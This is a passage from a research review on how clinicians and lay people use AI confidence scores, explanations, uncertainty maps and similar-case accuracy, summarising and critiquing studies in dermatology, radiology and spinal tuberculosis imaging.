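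*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) found no effect of displayed confidence on trust, in a sample four times as large. The 116 participants were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 dermatology residents and one nurse consultant. Each diagnosed 15 magnified images of skin lesions, including one repeat, as melanoma or nevus (an ordinary mole). They did this in three rounds at least two weeks apart, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with the diagnosis and an explanation. In the second and third rounds, they also rated their trust in each AI decision from 1 to 10.

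The explanation listed the features the model had detected, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion, and outlined their locations. It showed confidence only through its wording. Participants read that there was strong evidence for a feature if the model's score for it was above 0.7 after temperature scaling, and they read weaker wording if the score was lower. The researchers classed a prediction as high-confidence if at least one feature had strong evidence.

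| Prediction | Trust, diagnosis only | Trust, with explanation and confidence wording |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence (1,218 ratings) | 6.74 | 6.95 |
| Low-confidence (496 ratings) | 6.67 | 6.96 |

The difference in the last column is 0.01 points (p = 0.6). With the wording, however, the dermatologists were slightly surer of their own diagnoses for high-confidence predictions (7.82) than for low-confidence ones (7.69, p = 0.039). Without the wording, those ratings were 7.54 and 7.47, and the difference was not significant.

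A small sample is unlikely to explain this null result. In the breast study, trust was about 0.27 points higher on a five-point scale with high confidence scores than with low ones, or roughly half a point on a ten-point scale. With 1,714 ratings, Chanda and colleagues would very probably have detected a difference that large. The type of confidence information they displayed is a better explanation. The breast clinicians saw a percentage for the diagnosis itself, whereas the dermatologists saw a phrase about a feature and had to work out what it meant for the diagnosis. The model called a lesion melanoma if it detected at least two melanoma features, but one strong feature was enough for the prediction to count as certain. A dermatologist could therefore read "strong evidence" beside a diagnosis that depended on a second, weakly supported feature.

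The explanation may also have hidden any warning effect of the low-confidence wording. Between the second and third rounds, trust rose by 0.21 points for high-confidence predictions and by 0.29 for low-confidence ones. If weak wording lowered trust, the explanation that came with it raised trust by at least as much. Chanda and colleagues also had ratings for the same lesions before any confidence wording appeared, so they could check whether clinicians already trusted predictions for the low-confidence images less. Rezaeian and colleagues had no such check, so part of their low-score effect may come from the images.

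Chanda and colleagues are better known for reporting a 17.52% increase in trust when the AI explained its diagnoses. The averages in the table show a much smaller rise, from about 6.7 to 6.95 out of ten, or between 3% and 4%. The larger figure is presumably the average of the percentage change in each rating, which gives extra weight to rises from a low starting point. If one rating goes from 2 to 4 and another from 4 to 2, average trust stays the same, but the average percentage change is +25%. The rise is statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but it came on the participants' third look at the same lesions, and no comparison group saw the plain AI diagnosis twice.

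What the dermatologists did changed less than what they said:

| | Alone | With AI diagnosis | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (average of the rates for melanoma and nevus) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis improved accuracy by 6 points. Adding the explanation and the confidence wording improved it by less than one more point, which was not significant (p = 0.34). Agreement with the AI rose by 2.4 points with these additions (p = 0.009). When the AI was wrong, agreement rose by 4.8 points, but there were few such cases and the result is compatible with anything from a 1-point fall to an 11-point rise. Trust and agreement increased without a clear gain in accuracy, which is not what calibrated trust should look like, although the data can't show that the explanations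 made over-reliance worse.

The effect of explanations also varied somewhat with experience. Participants who took part in regular scientific discussions about dermoscopy (examining skin with a magnifying instrument) gained more from the explanations than from the AI diagnosis alone. Those who rarely did dermoscopy were the most accurate group when they saw only the AI diagnosis, but their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. The correlation between experience and benefit was weak, at 0.2.

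Chanda and colleagues also tested whether dermatologists trusted the AI more when its reasons matched their own. For melanoma, they did to some extent (a correlation of 0.23). For nevi, the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because the model's most common reason was "melanoma simulator", a label many participants did not agree with. Whether the dermatologists agreed with the diagnosis affected their trust much more. Trust averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they didn't. Any effect of changing the wording from "strong" to "some" was unlikely to be noticeable next to that 2.75-point difference.

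### Uncertainty maps for spinal tuberculosis

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, gave physicians a more detailed signal. Their model outlines infected tissue on MRI scans, a step in planning surgery. To estimate its uncertainty, they used a method called Monte Carlo dropout:

1. Run the same scan through the network 30 times, each time with a random part of the network switched off.
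2. Repeat this with five versions of the model, which gives 150 predictions for each pixel.
3. Compute from these how uncertain the model is about each pixel, and show the result as a heat map over the scan.

In 50 patients from two other hospitals, 2.1% of pixels were wrong in the third of cases where the maps showed the least uncertainty, compared with 18.4% in the third where they showed the most. Duan and colleagues also tested an uncertainty cut-off for whole cases. They called an outline unreliable if its overlap with a radiologist's outline was below 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 71% of cases above the uncertainty cut-off had an unreliable outline, compared with about 10% of those below it.

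Nine physicians (three residents, three attending physicians and three associate chief physicians) then each reviewed 30 of these cases, 15 with the AI's outline alone and 15 with the outline and the map, for a total of 270 evaluations.

| | Outline alone | With uncertainty map |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (1–5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 s | 38.6 s |

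All three differences were statistically significant. Trust rose most among residents, from 2.8 to 3.7, and least among associate chief physicians, from 3.5 to 3.9. But each level had only three people, so the gap could reflect individual personalities as much as seniority.

Whether the extra trust was warranted depends on which cases it went to. Duan and colleagues had chosen ten cases with good outlines, ten with medium ones and ten with poor ones. A good uncertainty map should lower trust in the poor ones. An average rise of 0.6 points could mean that trust rose by 1.4 on the 20 better cases and fell by 1.0 on the 10 poor ones, which would be excellent calibration. It could equally mean that trust rose by 0.6 on every case. Duan and colleagues did not report trust separately by outline quality, so we can't tell which happened.

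The quality ratings are somewhat worrying because physicians rated outlines with a map as better, even though the map doesn't alter the outline. Unless the random split happened to put better outlines in that group, the map made the AI's work look better than it was. Saving seven seconds of review time is welcome if physicians spent less time on sound outlines and more on doubtful ones, but the study did not measure whether they found or corrected the errors. The map highlighted the region the AI got wrong in four of the five cases where it had clearly failed, but this doesn't show what physicians did when they saw the map. In the fifth case, a physician who relied on the map would have had no warning.

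Duan and colleagues suggest sending cases below the cut-off straight to automated measurement and the rest to a senior specialist. By their figures, about one in ten of the cases that skipped review would have an unreliable outline.

### What radiologists know and the AI doesn't

Even a clinician who understands a score perfectly has to combine it with her own judgement. Suppose 20% of patients like this one have pneumonia. A radiologist looks at the X-ray and puts the probability at 0.30, and the AI displays 0.80. Splitting the difference gives 0.55, which feels reasonable but is too low. Both estimates are above 20%, so both count as evidence *for* pneumonia. If the two were independent, the arithmetic would go like this:

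- The starting odds are 1 to 4.
- The AI's estimate corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, so it multiplies the starting odds by 16.
- The radiologist's estimate corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, so it multiplies them by about 1.7.
- The combined odds are about 6.9 to 1, a probability of 0.87.

But the two are unlikely to be independent, because both come from the same image. If the AI's score already reflects everything she noticed, her view adds nothing and the answer is 0.80. If her view rests on something the AI never received, such as a week of fever, it should count in full. She can't tell from a confidence score how much of her own evidence it already includes.

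In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues ran an experiment with professional radiologists, varying whether the radiologists had AI predictions and whether they had contextual information that the AI did not use. In an earlier abstract of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues report that contextual information improved diagnostic quality, but AI predictions did not uniformly improve it. In the abstract of the latest revision, from November 2025, they warn that full automation may not be the best choice when humans have information the AI lacks.

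Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the paper's four co-authors, has since written an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol calling for a clear separation of roles between AI systems and radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). They present no new data, but they question the assumption behind every display in this section, that a radiologist who sees the AI's output will make good use of it.

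### Why the results differ

The four studies of confidence displays asked different questions, so their results conflict less than they first seem to.

| Study | Signal | Was it informative? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bussone and colleagues | Percentage for one diagnosis | No, by design | High against low percentages |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | Probability for each of three diagnoses | Not reported | An earlier block without probabilities |
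| Chanda and colleagues | Wording about lesion features | Not reported | The same lesions, seen earlier without wording |
| Duan and colleagues | Heat map of uncertain pixels | Yes | Cases without the map |

The third column matters most for judging the clinicians. Ignoring a signal is a mistake only if the signal is worth something. Bussone's percentages were worth nothing, and the same goes for the ratings in Küper and colleagues' dermatology experiment, where apparent confidence was also unrelated to accuracy. Neither study can show whether clinicians would use a good score well. Rezaeian and colleagues and Chanda and colleagues used real model outputs, but did not report how much more often the model was right when its confidence was high. Without that figure, nobody can say how large a difference in trust would have been appropriate. (A score that is informative but wrongly calibrated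 brings problems of its own.)

The most likely reason the results on stated trust differ is that some signals addressed the decision more directly than others. A low percentage attached to the diagnosis had a small effect, while a phrase attached to a feature had none. The heat map raised average trust, but it was compared with showing no uncertainty information, so its result doesn't show whether high and low uncertainty affect trust differently. It is therefore consistent with either of the other two results.

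The studies consistently found that clinicians' trust in the AI closely tracked their agreement with it. In the breast experiment, the correlation between trusting the AI's suggestion and agreeing with it was 0.85, and the dermatologists' trust ratings fell by more than a third when they disagreed with the AI. A trust rating for a single case therefore seems to reflect mostly whether the AI's suggestion matched what the clinician already thought. This makes it a poor test of a confidence score, which is meant to help when the clinician and the AI disagree.

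None of the four studies found that a confidence display improved decisions. In the breast study, accuracy stayed the same when probabilities were shown. In the melanoma study, it barely changed when explanations and confidence wording were shown together. Bussone and colleagues had no condition without a percentage, and Duan and colleagues did not measure accuracy. The AI's advice clearly helped in both of the studies that compared it with working alone, so clinicians did not ignore the AI altogether.

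Researchers should be able to calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) from the melanoma data, separately for "strong" and "some" evidence, without recruiting new participants. Most of the dermatologists had diagnosed the same lesions alone in the first round, and Chanda and colleagues have made the data from all three rounds available.

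## What happens when the displayed confidence is wrong?

Suppose a dermatologist gets 75% of difficult lesions right on her own, and she disagrees with a skin tool about one of them. She should go with whichever is more likely to be right. If the tool shows 0.85 but is right only 65% of the time at that score, she will switch to its answer when she should have kept her own, so an overconfident display should produce over-reliance. If the tool shows 0.65 but is right 85% of the time, she will keep her answer when she should have switched, so an underconfident display should produce under-reliance. Some errors do no harm, such as a score of 0.95 that should be 0.85, because both are above 75% and lead her to the same choice.

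A tool's confidence scores can all be too high or too low by a similar amount, or they can be high on wrong answers and low on right ones. Researchers have studied both problems, but in lay people.

### High confidence on wrong answers

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 20 logic puzzles to 184 adults from the general public. Participants chose one of five answers, saw a simulated AI's suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI got half the puzzles right, while participants in a pilot study got about 26% right on their own.

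The confidence label was high for a right suggestion or low for a wrong one on eight puzzles, the reverse on seven, and medium on the other five. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label fitted the suggestion and by 2 points when it was misleading.

Fregosi and colleagues also compared how often people made each reliance error with how often they avoided it. In the table, a figure above 1 means the error was more common than the right choice.

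| Label | Rejecting right advice after a wrong first answer | Following wrong advice after a right first answer |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Medium | 1.44 | 0.07 |
| Low | 5.96 | 0.14 |

People who started with a wrong answer mostly accepted correct advice when it was labelled high-confidence and mostly rejected it when it was labelled low-confidence. People followed wrong advice more often when it was labelled high-confidence, but even then most of those who started with the right answer kept it. Despite the paper's title, underconfident labels probably did more harm than overconfident ones, especially since most first answers to puzzles this hard are wrong.

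The medium row is odd because wrong advice labelled medium misled fewer people than wrong advice labelled low. If the labels alone explained the results, it would have misled more. Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the differences between labels may be due to differences between puzzles, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge.

The study describes the eight puzzles as calibrated and the seven as miscalibrated, but calibration is a property of a group of cases, and every participant saw both sets mixed together. Across all 15 puzzles, the label correctly indicated whether to follow the advice 8 times, hardly better than chance. Someone who followed all advice labelled "high" and rejected all advice labelled "low" would do well on the eight puzzles and badly on the seven. The gap between 20 points and 2 therefore shows that people trusted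 the labels. It doesn't measure how much a hospital would gain by replacing a poorly calibrated tool with a well-calibrated one.

Participants also rated how useful each suggestion was, from 1 to 4. High-confidence suggestions averaged 2.48 and low-confidence ones 1.87. Suggestions with fitting labels averaged 2.21 and those with misleading labels 2.09, which Fregosi and colleagues take as a sign that people sensed the mismatch. That's possible, but the same difference would appear if, across the eight puzzles, a slightly larger share of the fitting labels than of the misleading ones were "high".

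### Scores that are ten points off

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) shifted all the AI's confidence scores instead. They recruited 126 people online through Prolific and asked them whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and could then change their own answer. People got about 65% right without help. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants practised on ten photographs, answered questions about the AI and then judged 30 more photographs without feedback.

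In a second experiment with 126 participants, Li and colleagues added three kinds of help during practice. They told people whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, gave feedback after each photograph, and reported overall accuracy at the end. In the table, misuse measures following wrong advice and disuse measures rejecting right advice.

| Help in practice | Average confidence | Noticed the error | Advice adopted | Misuse | Disuse | Accuracy gain |
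|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 60% | 29% | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| No | 70% | – | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| No | 80% | 26% | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| Yes | 60% | 76% | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| Yes | 70% | – | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| Yes | 80% | 74% | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

Without help, only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem, and most thought its confidence was about right. The group that saw the highest confidence scores adopted far more advice than the group that saw the lowest, but a trust questionnaire would not have detected this effect, because stated trust did not differ significantly between people with a miscalibrated AI and people with the well-calibrated one.

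As expected, overconfident scores increased misuse and underconfident scores increased disuse. Each reduced participants' accuracy gain by about 40–45% compared with well-calibrated scores, though participants still did better with the AI than alone.

Warning people about the problem hardly changed the accuracy gain (p = 0.623). About three quarters now recognised the problem, and misuse of the overconfident AI fell by about 10 points, but disuse rose by 7 points. Participants trusted both the AI's confidence scores and its predictions less, although the predictions were as accurate as before.

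Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an overconfident AI as they would an arrogant colleague. The wording of the warning may also have led people to reject the advice. It gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, whereas the real gap was 10. Anyone who subtracted 20 points from the AI's average confidence of 80% would have estimated its accuracy at 60%, which is lower than people's accuracy without the AI, so rejecting its advice would have been reasonable.

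That can't explain the other group, whose example was an AI that claims 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time. This should have encouraged people to follow the advice more often, but adoption rose only from 40% to 45%, which was not significant, and trust in the predictions fell. People seem to have taken incorrect confidence to mean that the AI was worse than it looked, even when it was better.

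### Could an inflated score ever help?

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that showing an AI as more confident than it was could improve the accuracy of people's final answers. They used data from thousands of interactions to model how people respond to AI advice, then altered the displayed confidence to improve those answers. They tested the altered scores on hundreds of participants, who were not specifically clinicians, in four tasks with images, text or tables.

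Inflating the displayed confidence makes sense if people give advice too little weight. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment did so, and seeing higher confidence scores might have helped them. But this does not support inflating every score. Li and colleagues' overconfident AI also got people to adopt more advice, but they gained less accuracy from it. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their changes to users' observed behaviour, which can differ between hospitals and change as staff get to know a tool. An inflated score would also mislead a clinician who uses it properly, for example by comparing it with her threshold for a biopsy.

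### How far these results apply to clinicians

Neither Fregosi and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested clinicians, so their figures should not be used to predict error rates on a ward. The effects probably run in the same direction for clinicians, because a clinician who can't check a score can do little but accept or ignore it. The size of the effects may be quite different, though. Clinicians have expertise that people guessing at logic puzzles lack, and Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists relied on AI less than lay people did in a similar experiment. An overconfident display might therefore mislead specialists less often, while an underconfident one could give them another reason to ignore advice they already underuse.

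Wrong advice can mislead clinicians. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using an AI tool to help diagnose autism were right 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to be more confident with the tool switched on, but their confidence did not depend on whether its suggestion was correct. The tool did not yet display the model's certainty, which the developers plan to add, so this result concerns the advice itself rather than a misleading confidence score.

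### Learning from immediate feedback

People might learn to correct for an inaccurate confidence score after using a tool for a while. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 lay participants from Prolific. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw a brief animation of coloured dots, the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, and its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and were immediately shown whether it was. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence score could help them judge.

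| Confidence score | Accuracy, first 10 rounds | Accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people shown confidence scores that were too high or too low did as well as those shown standard scores. The reversed scores were much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

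Li and Steyvers modelled the learning with a formula that has the same shape as Platt scaling, the correction that developers apply to a model's scores. If c is the displayed confidence and v is the user's belief that the AI is right, then:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the user's baseline trust and w is how strongly she responds to the score. On average, people started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they read a displayed 0.5 as about 0.65 and a displayed 0.9 as about 0.89.

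After each round, the user compares what happened (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with v, and moves b and w by a fraction of the difference. Suppose the AI shows 0.9 and is wrong. The difference is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. If the fraction is 0.1 for both, b falls to 0.51 and w to 0.49, and she will read the next 0.9 as 0.83. A few more such errors would bring her estimate close to the truth. But b and w change only when she learns whether the AI was right.

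The experiment also made learning unusually easy. The AI was wrong half the time, and its scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect user could have reached 97% accuracy. A clinical tool that is right 90% of the time would give its users far fewer errors to learn from.

### Physicians and a meaningless classification

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians feedback that was just as fast but harder to interpret. They recruited 241 self-described doctors through Prolific and, after excluding those who failed attention checks, analysed 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each physician decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low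 sensitivity, but it gave no confidence score.

The classification had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | High sensitivity | Low sensitivity | Correct rating |
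|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

Physicians treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients and thought the drug worked better for them. After the first experiment, they rated the reliability of the AI's classification at an average of 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Physicians who rated it higher did not follow it significantly more closely, so stated trust again did not predict behaviour.

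In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the classification look right. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, because fewer of the others got the drug. To avoid being misled, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group. With about 27 treated in one group and 17 in the other, a gap of 14 percentage points could still easily arise by chance, so one physician could reasonably remain unsure, but chance can't explain why 105 physicians erred in the same direction on average.

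The physicians' error is harder to excuse in the second experiment, where about 21 of the 30 patients in each group would recover whatever the physician did. In the "low sensitivity" group, a physician would typically treat 11 patients, of whom about 8 would recover, and leave 19 untreated, of whom about 13 would recover. The two recovery rates are almost the same, yet physicians rated the drug 47 out of 100 for this group.

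Vinas and colleagues accept that some of this may be sensible deference. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients and may have assumed that someone had validated the AI. But the team had earlier found the same pattern in lay internet users, so medical training did not obviously protect against it.

The contrast with Li and Steyvers's lay participants probably has more to do with the feedback than with who took part. Their participants learned directly whether the AI had been right. The physicians only saw whether patients recovered, and had to work out what that implied about the classification. Feedback in clinical practice is usually closer to what the physicians received.

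### Outcomes that arrive late or never

In routine care, even that kind of feedback is often missing. A biopsy result may take weeks and go to a different doctor. If a nurse acts on an alert and the patient stays well, she can't tell whether she prevented a deterioration or responded to a false alarm.

Whether clinicians discover that the displayed confidence was wrong also depends on whether they followed the advice. If a dermatologist follows an overconfident "melanoma" and takes a biopsy, she will learn of the error from the benign result. If she rejects a correct but underconfident "melanoma", she takes no biopsy, and the cancer may be found a year later at another clinic. Under-reliance on positive findings can therefore hide the evidence that would correct it. By contrast, an error in a confident "benign" can stay hidden when she follows the advice, because nobody checks the lesion.

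Asking clinicians to think harder about their trust in an AI doesn't replace accurate confidence information. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians made diagnoses from a medical history and an AI's list of possible diagnoses. Some also had to judge how far to trust the AI, but had no material to check that judgement against. Their diagnoses were no more accurate than the other physicians', and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%.

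A hospital can find the error more easily than a single clinician because it can pool cases. Suppose a tool is right 75% of the time when it shows a confidence of 0.9. To detect the difference with 80% power at the 5% level, the hospital would need about 40 cases with that score and a known outcome. If the tool is right 85% of the time, it would need a little over 300. If outcomes are known for only one case in five, the total number of cases needed at that score rises to about 200 and 1,600 respectively, and the known outcomes may not be typical of the rest. Few clinicians will see that many cases at one score, and fewer will remember them accurately, so the hospital has to keep the record and report back to its staff, for instance by showing the tool's accuracy on similar past cases.

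## Which way of showing reliability works best?

Few studies have compared one way of showing reliability with another, and the experiments that did mostly used lay people. They suggest that information about the case at hand helps more than a single accuracy figure for the whole tool, but also that people follow a case-specific signal even when it is misleading.

The nurse looking after the man with a predicted probability of 0.82 could see his result in any of these forms:

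| Format | What the nurse might see | What she doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Risk 82%" | How firm the estimate is |
| Frequency | "Of 100 patients with this score, 82 need intensive care" | How firm the estimate is |
| Word or colour | "High risk", in red | Whether the probability is 0.70 or 0.99 |
| Distribution plot | A shape centred on 82%, stretching from 60% to 95% | How often the tool is right |
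| Prediction set | "Intensive care", or both possible outcomes | Which outcome in the set is more likely |
| Overall accuracy | "This tool is right 80% of the time" | Anything about this patient |
| Similar cases | "Right for 31 of 40 similar patients" | What counted as similar |

The first two give the same information if the model is calibrated. The others differ in content as well as form, so when one of them does better in an experiment, the reason may be the information it gave or how easy it was to read.

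### Percentages and frequencies

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared four displays in a skin cancer task. The 50 participants had no training in diagnosing skin cancer. Each judged 15 images, three of melanomas and 12 of ordinary moles, then saw a real model's answer and could change their own. The model was right on 12 of the 15. One group saw no confidence information, and the other three saw the model's confidence as a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage or a calibrated frequency.

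Participants disagreed with the model in 375 of 750 decisions. Cao and colleagues checked whether participants switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was higher, and how often they switched when it was wrong.

| Display | Did switching rise with the model's confidence? | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence | No (p = 0.616) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | No (p = 0.968) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
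| Calibrated percentage | No (p = 0.796) | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | Yes (p < 0.001) | 12 of 21 (57%) |

Only participants who saw frequencies adjusted their reliance to the model's confidence. But no display reduced over-reliance, and the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance (p = 0.722). Across all four groups, participants switched in 53% of disagreements both when the model was wrong (46 of 86) and when it was right (154 of 289), so overall they did not tell good advice from bad.

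The frequency display had little chance to reduce over-reliance in this experiment. Of the 86 disagreements with wrong advice, 43 were over one image, where the model's raw confidence was 0.94, and 37 were over another, where it was 0.82. Someone who had learned to follow high confidence would have accepted at least the first error.

The test of calibration was also weak. Calibration changed the displayed confidence by an average of only 8 points, which is probably too little for people to notice. The result shows only that a small correction to a percentage made no visible difference to lay people who weren't using the percentage anyway.

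The frequency display was also worded unusually. For a calibrated confidence of 72%, participants read "In 100 samples like this, AI would predict 72 to be benign", and then that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. It would be simpler and more natural to say that 72 of 100 lesions with this score are benign. In Cao and colleagues' version, the last number is roughly the square of the confidence, so it varies more from case to case. Confidences of 60% and 90% become about 36 and 81 out of 100. Participants may have responded to that wider spread rather than the frequency format itself.

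Each group had only about a dozen people, and the paper compares four separate analyses instead of directly testing whether the frequency group differed from the rest. The people who saw frequencies also didn't feel they understood the model's confidence any better than those who saw percentages. The frequency format is worth testing on clinicians, but this evidence is too weak to justify choosing it for a hospital display.

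When participants disagreed with the model, they were also less likely to switch if they had first called the lesion cancer than if they had called it benign. They initially called 59% of the lesions cancer, although only 20% were. Their reluctance to drop a suspicion of cancer is understandable, and a measure that treats every refusal of correct advice as equally bad will make these participants look worse than they are.

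### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

Developers often report one accuracy figure for a tool. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) argues that clinicians need to know how the tool performed on past cases similar to the current one. The abstract cites a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Showing overall accuracy did not improve decisions. Showing performance on similar cases did, and it was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident".

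Although the article is about physicians, its participants were not physicians. Its experiment is almost certainly the one that *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) had already described, which recruited US adults through Prolific and asked them to guess whether people in California earned more or less than $80,000 a year. Both papers report the same number of participants and the same five conditions, and four of the later article's five authors worked on the earlier experiment.

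Behzad and colleagues produced the similar-case figure with a second model:

1. Train a model on the original task. Theirs was right about 80% of the time on new people.
2. Go back through the training data and label each prediction right or wrong.
3. Train a decision tree to predict those labels from the person's details. The tree sorts people into small groups, such as those with a similar age, job and education.
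4. For a new person, find the matching group and show the share of its members for whom the first model was right.

One of the five groups worked without AI, and a second saw only the AI's answer. The other three saw the answer along with a statement that the AI was 80% accurate, its confidence in that answer, or both its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people. Everyone did ten practice cases and then 40 that counted, and learned after each case whether they had been right. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40. The researchers chose these errors so that about half had a suitably low confidence score and the rest had a misleadingly high one.

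The published regression coefficients make it possible to estimate how often a participant of average age, with a typical practice score, would have followed the AI:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice, low score | Followed wrong advice, high score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 63% | 84% | 79.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 94% | 70% | 88% | 79.6% |
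| Confidence | 96% | 50% | 94% | 82.5% |
| Similar-case accuracy | 97% | 48% | 91% | 81.5% |

(The "low" and "high" columns refer to the same people in every row, including the groups that saw no score.)

People without the AI got 78.0% right. Gurney and colleagues report that showing the AI's overall accuracy did little to improve decisions, and the table suggests why. Seeing this figure made people somewhat more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, which is about all a number can do when it is the same for every case.

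The other claims are harder to reconcile with the original results. A plain confidence score helped at least as much as similar-case accuracy, although the abstract of the later article does not mention this. When the AI was wrong but confident, people were significantly more likely to follow it if they saw either signal than if they saw only its answer. Similar-case accuracy misled people slightly less often than confidence did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Similar-case accuracy most clearly helped people follow more of the right advice and reject more of the wrong advice that came with a low score.

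The gain was also small. People who saw similar-case accuracy got one more decision right out of 40 than people who saw only the AI's answer. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a difference of that size could be due to chance. The paper's statistically significant result comes from comparing the similar-case group with people who had no AI.

Self-reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups, even though their behaviour did.

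The idea has some support from other tasks. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people how an AI performed on particular subgroups of cases. In studies with 225 participants who judged fake reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds, these descriptions could increase the accuracy of people working with the AI.

In medicine, similar-case accuracy could reveal problems that a calibrated confidence score misses. The skin model in the earlier example gave every image a confidence of 0.9, but was right for 95% of sharp images and 45% of blurred ones. Accuracy on similar images would warn the dermatologist about the blurred ones, but only if the developers had included blur in their measure of similarity. If they matched patients on age and sex alone, she would see about 90% for both sharp and blurred images.

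Small groups cause another problem. If the tool was right for 8 of 10 similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere between 49% and 94%. Narrowing that to within about 5 points either way would take roughly 250 patients, and by then many of them may not be very similar. One compromise is to blend the local count with the overall accuracy:

blended accuracy = (k + m × a) / (n + m)

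Here the tool was right for k of n similar cases, a is its overall accuracy, and m is the weight given to a, measured in cases. If a is 0.8 and m is 20, then 5 right out of 10 becomes 70%, while 50 out of 100 becomes 55%. The more similar cases there are, the more they affect the estimate. Developers should also count only cases that the model did not see in training. The income model was right 90% of the time on its training data but only 80% on new people, so a count based on training cases would overstate its accuracy.

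### Lists of possible diagnoses

Two experiments with lay people recruited online have tested conformal prediction sets, which get longer when the model is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. The changing length seems to have helped, either because it showed how uncertain the model was or because it left fewer options to consider in easy cases.

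*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang et al., 2024) used a tougher comparison, which included showing only the model's single best answer. For easy images, people did no better with prediction sets, and sometimes did worse. The sets helped most with images unlike those in the training data, especially when the sets were short, even though the formal guarantee does not cover such images.

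A dermatologist might respond differently. A short list can jog the memory of lay people naming an object in a photograph, but she already knows the common diagnoses. If the list contains melanoma and an ordinary mole, she has to decide whether to take a biopsy, and the list doesn't show whether the probability of melanoma is 0.2 or 0.8. Such lists may be more useful for rare diseases that a clinician might not think of.

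### Plots of the model's uncertainty

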